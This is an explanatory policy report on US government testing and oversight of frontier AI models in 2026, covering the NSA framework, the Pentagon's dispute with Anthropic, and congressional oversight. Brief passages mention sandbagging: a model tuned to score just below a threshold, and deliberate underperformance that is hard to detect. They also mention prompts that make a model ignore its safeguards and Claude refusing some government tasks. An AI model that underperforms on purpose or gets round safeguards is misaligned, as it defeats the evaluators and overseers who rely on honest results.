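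The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, but the order gives none of them a veto. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model, because developers are to ask "the Federal Government" whether theirs qualifies. The NSA's director would probably decide that too, since his agency knows most about the hacking techniques the tests would cover.

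Suppose a developer is training a model that finds software flaws better than most human experts. The developer can approach the government before training is finished, because the order applies to models still under development. Officials then assess the model and may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate". If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as a bank or an electricity company that needs time to repair its systems, and later to the public.

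Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If the developer gave the model to banks two months before the public, the government could have it about three months before the public.

The developer and the government choose those partners together. This gives officials some influence over a commercially important decision, because companies with early access can fix their weaknesses before their competitors do. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements over which partners to choose. Since the arrangement is voluntary, a developer could presumably go ahead with its own choice.

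The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. The NSA therefore cannot use the order to block a model, but the order expressly leaves agencies' powers under other laws unchanged. A developer that ignored the framework would break no rule in the order, but it might still want the government as a customer.

### What Memorandum 11 asks of the agencies

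The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden had signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Biden's memorandum had already told the NSA to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks, though it made a civilian institute in the Commerce Department the main contact for developers.

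Biden's government also issued a companion framework that listed uses of AI the agencies had to avoid, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights. Memorandum 11 cancels the earlier memorandum's "associated guidance", which presumably includes that list. It substitutes a general statement that the agencies must not use American AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

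The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The criticism is fair on surveillance, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what other laws already forbid. For example, the ban would not stop the FBI from using an AI model to run more of its warrantless Section 702 searches for Americans' names and summarise the results.

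The most important part of the memorandum for AI companies concerns security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. One aim is to prevent malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies may also share intelligence about threats, attack a company's systems in joint exercises to find weaknesses, and help vet its staff and secure its data centres.

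These services could be valuable, because an agency might know that a job applicant had worked for a foreign intelligence service, which the company could not discover from a CV. But the agency would also learn who was joining the company and perhaps what they would be working on. Officers who help to protect a data centre also learn where it is vulnerable. The rules on handling Americans' information still apply, but the memorandum does not specify what the agencies may keep or use for other purposes.

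The memorandum directs the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens America's security, economy or "strategic competitiveness". This covers chips, models, applications and "governance and policies", so a European law that put American developers at a disadvantage might be an intelligence target. The instruction changes the agencies' priorities without giving them new powers, so an agency that wanted to read a European regulator's email would still need a legal basis.

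Officials were to add a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days, by 3 September. The annex could not lawfully override a statute, but it could qualify the statement on surveillance or expand the partnerships. The public cannot know whether it does either, because the memorandum says only that the annex would address "sensitive national security issues".

Companies are free to refuse a security partnership, but the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to switch off or weaken an AI system that the armed forces depend on. That same month, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 during a dispute between the government and the company, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta,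 2026).

### The unpublished framework and who takes part

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it and planned to brief companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. However, the Croatian news site tportal, relaying Axios in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had submitted comments on a draft. It also reported that the White House was withholding the criteria for covered models and how they would be tested from everyone except developers and researchers who needed the information. A White House official said the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified.

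On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". According to ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba*, he did not name any companies, confirm that the NSA had received a model before its release, or say whether the voluntary system was fully working. The NSA might use a model on the developer's computers, run it on the government's own, or use it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba's statement could therefore refer to buying finished products as well as testing unreleased ones.

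The White House told developers in August that the system would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The NSA can test such a model after publication without asking anyone. But the developer cannot withdraw it once others have copied it, so an early warning would be most useful for models of this kind.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate civilian body within the Commerce Department, also tests models and has agreements with five developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that companies supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that its testers could see what the models could do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

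No official list shows which developers take part in the framework that Executive Order 14409 created. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that his company had submitted Astra, its most capable model, for review, and called the process "productive". However, he then mentioned working with "safety institutes", so OpenAI may have dealt mainly with CAISI, and his statement does not establish that the NSA tested Astra.

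| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Commented on the draft framework | Publicly said it submitted a model for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, Astra |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Not known |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Not known |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| xAI | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | Not known |

A gap in the table does not mean that a company stayed out. CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The White House also said it was working with many more companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

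### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, about two months after Clayton became director of national intelligence. Intelligence agencies had already been seeking a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

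The force is not an intelligence agency, however. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* named its vice-chairs as Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The force will examine risks to banks, energy, transport, farming and water supplies. According to press reports, its charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Congress would probably have to create this requirement, which would give the government information that companies can now keep to themselves.

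The force held its first meeting in mid-October and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models, the conservative site RedState reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton said afterwards that the force had agreed on a way to ensure companies carried out the accord they had signed with Trump in September. He did not explain how the force would deal with a company that did not comply. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted in October that no published document gave the force power to enforce the accord.

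If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement, the force must report by about 1 February 2027. It had published no known findings by early December. Two Democratic members of Congress have criticised the project. Lori Trahan complained that it had no authority from Congress and no lasting strategy, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would protect anyone or merely improve the government's image.

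The Justice Department's task force is more directly connected to investigations. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which to prioritize, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's force. Its members include the FBI and the National Security Division, whose lawyers handle espionage cases.

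Prosecutors must notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle the case. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that prosecutors may skip this step in an emergency, such as when they might lose evidence. The notices should prevent two offices from unknowingly investigating the same hacker. They could also give senior political appointees early knowledge of an investigation into an AI developer while other officials were negotiating with that developer about testing or contracts. The task force's published functions give Clayton no authority over prosecutors, but they do not prevent the task force from discussing a case with him.

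### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

Counterintelligence gives the FBI a lawful way into an American company, because a company that suspects it has a spy will often want the bureau's help. There is political pressure for more of this work. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. A case at OpenAI that autumn shows that suspicions of foreign spying can arise quickly and be hard to support.

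On 30 September OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI studied the device with its own AI models, concluded that a particular employee had planted it and called the FBI. On 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

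CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reported the criminal complaint's allegation that Alfozan used an office tool to find out where executives met and how many people the rooms held. The complaint also alleges that someone used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask how to build, hide and remotely operate a recorder. On 5 October, according to the complaint, he entered the conference room and looked behind the television, and security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty.

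Prosecutors charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. Even so, Blanche called the case an alleged attempt "by a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications and said such theft was a serious threat to national security. Clayton said the case showed why the United States had to win the race for superintelligence.

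The officials' statements went beyond the evidence presented in court. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

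A prosecutor told Tse that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. This evidence still needs an explanation, but it does not show that a foreign government had anything to do with the recorder. Alfozan's lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

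Prosecutors have brought heavier charges when they believed they could prove more. They charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets about AI, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. In an earlier case, prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, according to the department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. They have made no such allegation against Alfozan.

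In early October the FBI would nevertheless have had good reason to look for a foreign sponsor. Someone had hidden a recorder in a room where executives met government officials, and the suspect was a foreign engineer with access to one of the world's leading AI projects. To investigate, agents might need to know who attended the meetings and what they discussed. They also now have recordings of dozens of those meetings. Federal wiretap law restricts the use and disclosure of illegally recorded conversations, so the FBI cannot freely share the recordings as intelligence. But agents can more easily keep and share what they learn from interviews and company records.

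OpenAI had asked for the FBI's help, and there is no sign that the bureau used the investigation for any other purpose. A company that had not called the FBI would have a harder time knowing why agents were asking about its research, or whether they had already recruited one of its employees.

### How much of the testing needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the NSA's benchmark secret. If one of its tests required a model to break into a particular make of router, foreign spies could learn from the published test that the NSA knew how to do it. Detailed results might show which attacks the United States could soon automate. Developers could also train their models on published questions, or adjust a model to score just below the threshold while remaining dangerous.

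These arguments apply better to the tests than to the framework. A foreign spy would gain little from knowing how many days the NSA has to answer a developer, who reviews a disputed decision or how long officials may keep a copy of a model. The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, provides no appeal and creates no rights a developer could enforce in court. The framework may deal with some of these questions, but outsiders cannot check.

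Supporters of the present system can reply that a voluntary scheme needs fewer safeguards, since a developer who thinks the NSA is being unreasonable can leave. That argument is weaker for a company that hopes to sell models to the Pentagon than for one with no government business. Secrecy also makes it harder to join. Semafor noted that companies left out of the August briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the rules.

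The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The White House could meet much of this demand without publishing any test questions. Each year the DNI's office publishes how many people the agencies targeted under Section 702, but not their names, and the government could similarly publish how many models it had tested and how many were covered. Bobby Inman's voluntary review of cryptography papers around 1980, which also dealt with sensitive techniques, had a public appeals procedure.

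The official who refused to publish unclassified material weakened the government's case. Protecting offensive secrets is a good reason to classify a benchmark, but not for the White House to withhold rules that officials did not think worth classifying.

### Whether the NSA can test hacking tools and also want to use them

General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. In 2026 he created a task force from both organisations to put commercial AI models on their most secret networks, according to a Politico report described in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Much of the task force's technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, which Memorandum 11 also assigns to help companies protect their models. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told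 Politico that AI was becoming essential to offensive and defensive operations.

The NSA's interest in using these models is part of why it is qualified to test them. People who break into well-defended networks are good judges of whether a model could do the same, and they know techniques that no civilian tester has seen. CAISI is the obvious alternative, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that it lacks the staff and computing power of the large technology companies. If the government relied on CAISI alone, it might badly underestimate a dangerous model.

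The conflict becomes serious when a test reveals something the NSA could use. Suppose a model being tested by the NSA discovers an unknown flaw in software used by hospitals, banks and a foreign defence ministry. If the NSA tells the software company, all its users become safer. If it stays silent, it can use the flaw to read the ministry's files, but a criminal may discover the flaw too. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse, which includes the NSA, to find such flaws and coordinate repairs. American agencies also have an older joint process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. The order does not mention that process or require the NSA to report every flaw found in a test.

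A weakness in the AI model itself creates the same temptation. Testers might find a prompt that makes the model ignore its safeguards, and a foreign government might run its office systems on the same model. The developer would expect to be told so that it could fix the weakness, but the NSA's spies might prefer to leave it in place.

The NSA also benefits from getting a model early. For up to 30 days, the government could have a powerful hacking tool that banks and electricity companies did not yet have, and the NSA could use it against foreign networks before their owners could prepare. A lower threshold would cover more models, so the director has some reason to set it low even if he is honest about the danger.

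The NSA faced this conflict in the 1978 dispute over the telephone scrambler, when its codebreakers prevailed over the officials who protected American communications. A wrong decision about a frontier model could do far more harm by leaving a flaw unfixed in software that millions of people use.

The NSA could reasonably both test models and plan operations if its testers could not pass a model to its operations planners, and if someone outside the agency checked the records of the model's use. Executive Order 14409 allows such rules, because it makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use as well as confidentiality. Those requirements would be in the unpublished framework, so foreign customers of an American developer cannot know whether the NSA may use the developer's unreleased model against them.

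## The US government's open pressure on Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, the Defense Department was trying to get rid of Anthropic's models while the NSA, which is part of the department, was seeking access to frontier models. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human control. The government responded with public orders, a national security label and a threat to compel the company's help. In June it also used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. The dispute shows that a government can put heavy pressure on a developer without acting in secret.

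### How a contract dispute became a national security case

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, reconstructed the dispute from emails, sworn statements and government files. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for some purposes it forbade to other customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but its terms always barred the two disputed uses. The Pentagon nevertheless gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

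In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records about Americans that only an AI model could combine into a picture of each person's life.

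On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if Amodei refused, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

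The paperwork came afterwards, with a four-page risk memorandum by Michael dated 2 March and a formal designation that Hegseth signed the next day. Pentagon rules required the department's intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it himself. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they remained in place.

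### The arguments on each side

The government argued that elected leaders and their appointees must control the tools the armed forces fight with. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Anthropic's Washington case. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

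Michael said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it ever needed an exception to the two limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. A commander who relied on Claude could reasonably worry about both. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance, and the government saw no reason for a company to add its own rules.

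Anthropic replied that it knew its model's weaknesses better than its customers did, and that it had never tried to stop a particular operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation his executive had asked about. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In Anthropic's view, the government was free to buy a different model, but not to punish the company for publicly explaining why it would not sell on the Pentagon's terms.

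The two sides also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to Claude. Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train a harmful limit into the next version.

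That fear has some basis, because the UK AI Security Institute's experiment showed how hard it is to detect deliberate underperformance. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, so the same argument would apply to OpenAI or Google. The government said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press.

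### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, before Lin in California. The other statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 law on supply chains. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days after receiving notice to challenge an exclusion under section 4713 in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

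Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and that the government should have let Anthropic respond first. She also found that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms did not make it an adversary likely to commit sabotage. The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with the company. Anthropic lost one important claim, because Lin found it had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional authority by telling agencies to stop using its products.

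The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and on 8 April refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users. In one such case, which Lin had discussed, the Centers for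 Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, writing that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let a defense secretary make any contractor choose between accepting his demands and receiving a national security label.

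Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The two readings of the statutes can both be right, since only section 3252 requires an adversary. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, and Lin's account of it fits the evidence better. The memorandum named Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for treating the company as a threat, and the memorandum's author was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic two days later.

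The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other agencies can use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case. In California, Lin's ruling led to a permanent injunction.

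### The export control order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models remained available. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models.

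Under American export law, giving a foreigner in California access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The Commerce Department regulates such exports mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It did this to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of AI chips to China, and the public found out when Nvidia told its investors.

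The public learned of the June order from Anthropic, and most of what outsiders knew about its terms came from the company's description. Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. EIN Presswire linked the order to concerns about the models' security capabilities, presumably their skill at hacking. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

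Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restriction in a letter to Anthropic on 30 June, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. He lifted it after the company added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The order lasted 18 days, but customers went without the models for 19 because Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

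No court is known to have ruled on the order before Lutnick withdrew it. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law behind much of Anthropic's California case. The company could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But Daniel Bernstein's constitutional challenge to the encryption controls took four years to succeed in an appeals court. Even if a judge had acted as quickly as Lin did in March, the order would have been almost over by the time of the ruling.

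### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before those of other customers. A company that wilfully refuses can face criminal penalties. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and most of its powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

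The act suits products that a company already sells, such as steel or ventilators. Hegseth wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic had never offered. The Commerce Department's rules allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The government could have replied that the product was the same and only the contract would change. Its case would have been weaker if it had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove built-in limits, because Anthropic would then have had to make something new.

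Lin thought the threat undermined the supply chain designation, since it treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than dangerous to it. The government could fairly reply that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the armed forces cannot do without it. But it is harder to explain why the Pentagon would still want a contract with a company it really expected to sabotage its systems.

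### What each method discloses and how quickly a company can challenge it

The government's least conspicuous option is to stop buying from a company. Officials can usually end a contract for the government's convenience and pay the company's costs, or let the contract expire. Both of Lin's rulings left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully.

| Method | What the government must disclose | What a company can challenge | How quickly |
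|---|---|---|---|
| Ending or refusing a contract | Most large unclassified awards, but seldom why it stopped buying from someone | Breach of contract, an unfair competition, or retaliation for speech | Up to 100 days for a protest to the Government Accountability Office, often longer in court |
| Supply chain designation | A notice to congressional committees and, under section 4713, to the company | Whether the designation fits the statute and respects constitutional rights | For Anthropic, 17 days for a temporary order in California and about six months for a final ruling in each court |
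| Export control order | A letter to the company, with no need to publish it | Mainly constitutional violations and clear excess of power | No known ruling within the 18 days the June order lasted |
| Defense Production Act order | An order to the company, under rules that are public | Whether the order fits the act and respects constitutional rights | Untested for an AI model |

A government notice does not always explain much. According to its brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic received a letter about the designation on 4 March but did not get the full determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

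### When covert means would add anything

The June order took two of the world's most capable models away from all their users within hours. An intelligence agency would find it hard to have as large an effect by secretly corrupting a model, and its officers would risk prosecution. Officials with a legal power this strong have little reason to use sabotage instead.

The government's open powers have gaps. Export controls can limit who receives a model, but they do not stop an American company from training one in the United States with American staff. A supply chain designation matters little to a developer that does not want government business. If officials wanted to slow such a company's research, they would need a new law, the company's agreement or some hidden means.

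Secrecy could also protect officials from losing in court. Lin's finding of retaliation relied heavily on two social media posts, a short memorandum and an email, and the government had to file its official record on the public docket. If officials had instead said nothing, let Anthropic's contracts expire and privately warned other contractors to avoid the company, Anthropic would have lost much of the same business with far less evidence of why. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic by quietly choosing other contractors. This kind of pressure is more likely than sabotage because officials can apply it with ordinary powers, without breaking into anything.

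Litigation limited the open measures. It stopped a boycott that might have crippled a leading AI developer, and it exposed the government's reasons to public criticism. But the D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude in force throughout, and the courts played no known part in ending the June order.

### Why a voluntary request may be hard to refuse

Seventeen former national security officials, including former DNI Avril Haines, told the D.C. Circuit in an October brief that companies might stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). CCIA, a technology trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk.

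If an NSA official asked a developer for early access to a model, the developer would know without being told that the Pentagon can label the company a risk, that the Commerce Department can restrict its next model by letter, and that Memorandum 11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. If the developer agreed, outsiders could not tell whether it did so out of patriotism, commercial interest or fear.

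While Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, it briefed agencies on its model Mythos and spent its own money helping to secure important software. It may have wanted to repair relations with the government, but it had also long argued that defenders should get tools like Mythos early. There is no public evidence that any developer joined the government's testing programme because it feared punishment.

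Anthropic also showed that a developer can refuse. It kept its two restrictions, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its revenue grew between April and June. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits against the government and had many private customers. A smaller developer that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income might have given in before the deadline, and the public might never have heard of the dispute.

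## Who checks the agencies, and how well the checks work in 2026

Anthropic could fight the government in court because it knew what the government had done. If an agency acts secretly, its target may never find out, and only a fairly small group of people with access to classified files can notice that something is wrong. Most of them either work for the president or depend on the agencies for information.

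| Check | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees of Congress | What the agencies report, and any documents they agree to hand over | Nothing directly, but the committees influence budgets, laws and appointments |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's files and staff | Nothing directly, but they report to Congress and refer crimes to prosecutors |
| Government lawyers | Plans that officials bring to them | An operation, if their superiors accept the advice |
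| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Nothing, because it only advises |
| FISA Court | Applications for surveillance, and the rules for Section 702 | Surveillance that needs its approval |
| Ordinary courts | Evidence that the government does not withhold | Unlawful acts, if someone is able to sue |

### The intelligence committees and the detention study

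The two intelligence committees can question officials, hold up legislation and authorise less money than the president wants. Their power over the budget is limited because other committees decide how much the agencies actually receive. DeVine writes that two other things weaken oversight: members of the House committee normally have to leave after eight years, which makes it hard to build expertise, and few voters take an interest in intelligence.

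The committees also need the agencies to tell them the truth, which the CIA did not do about its detention programme. From 2002 the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated some of them with methods that included waterboarding. It told the Senate committee's leaders about the methods in September 2002, after it had begun to use them. The other members heard about them four years later, shortly before President Bush announced the programme to the public.

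The committee began examining the records after The New York Times reported in December 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole programme. The CIA made the committee's staff work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on a computer network that the agency ran but that was supposed to keep the committee's files separate. The staff went through more than six million pages there.

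In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. It concluded that the methods had not been effective for getting intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The CIA admitted to serious mistakes but denied deliberately misleading anyone. Most of the committee's Republicans opposed the study, partly because the staff had interviewed nobody at the CIA.

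By then the two sides were in dispute over the network. In January 2014 CIA employees searched the committee's part of it because they suspected that the staff had obtained an internal CIA review the agency had not meant to hand over. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the CIA of the search on the Senate floor in March and said that about 900 documents or pages had disappeared from the network in 2010. The CIA's director, John Brennan, denied any hacking. A CIA lawyer had already reported Feinstein's staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

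In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and that the report to the Justice Department relied on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein. A review board he had set up then recommended no punishment, and the Justice Department prosecuted neither side.

The study led Congress in 2015 to limit CIA and military interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual. But Barack Obama had already closed the programme in 2009, so the committee documented abuses that it had failed to stop.

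A committee investigating whether an agency had altered a commercial AI model would probably face the same difficulty. It would need the original weights, the altered weights and a log of who made the changes, all of which might be on the agency's computers. If the agency handed over the wrong version, few of the committee's staff could tell.

### Congress in 2026

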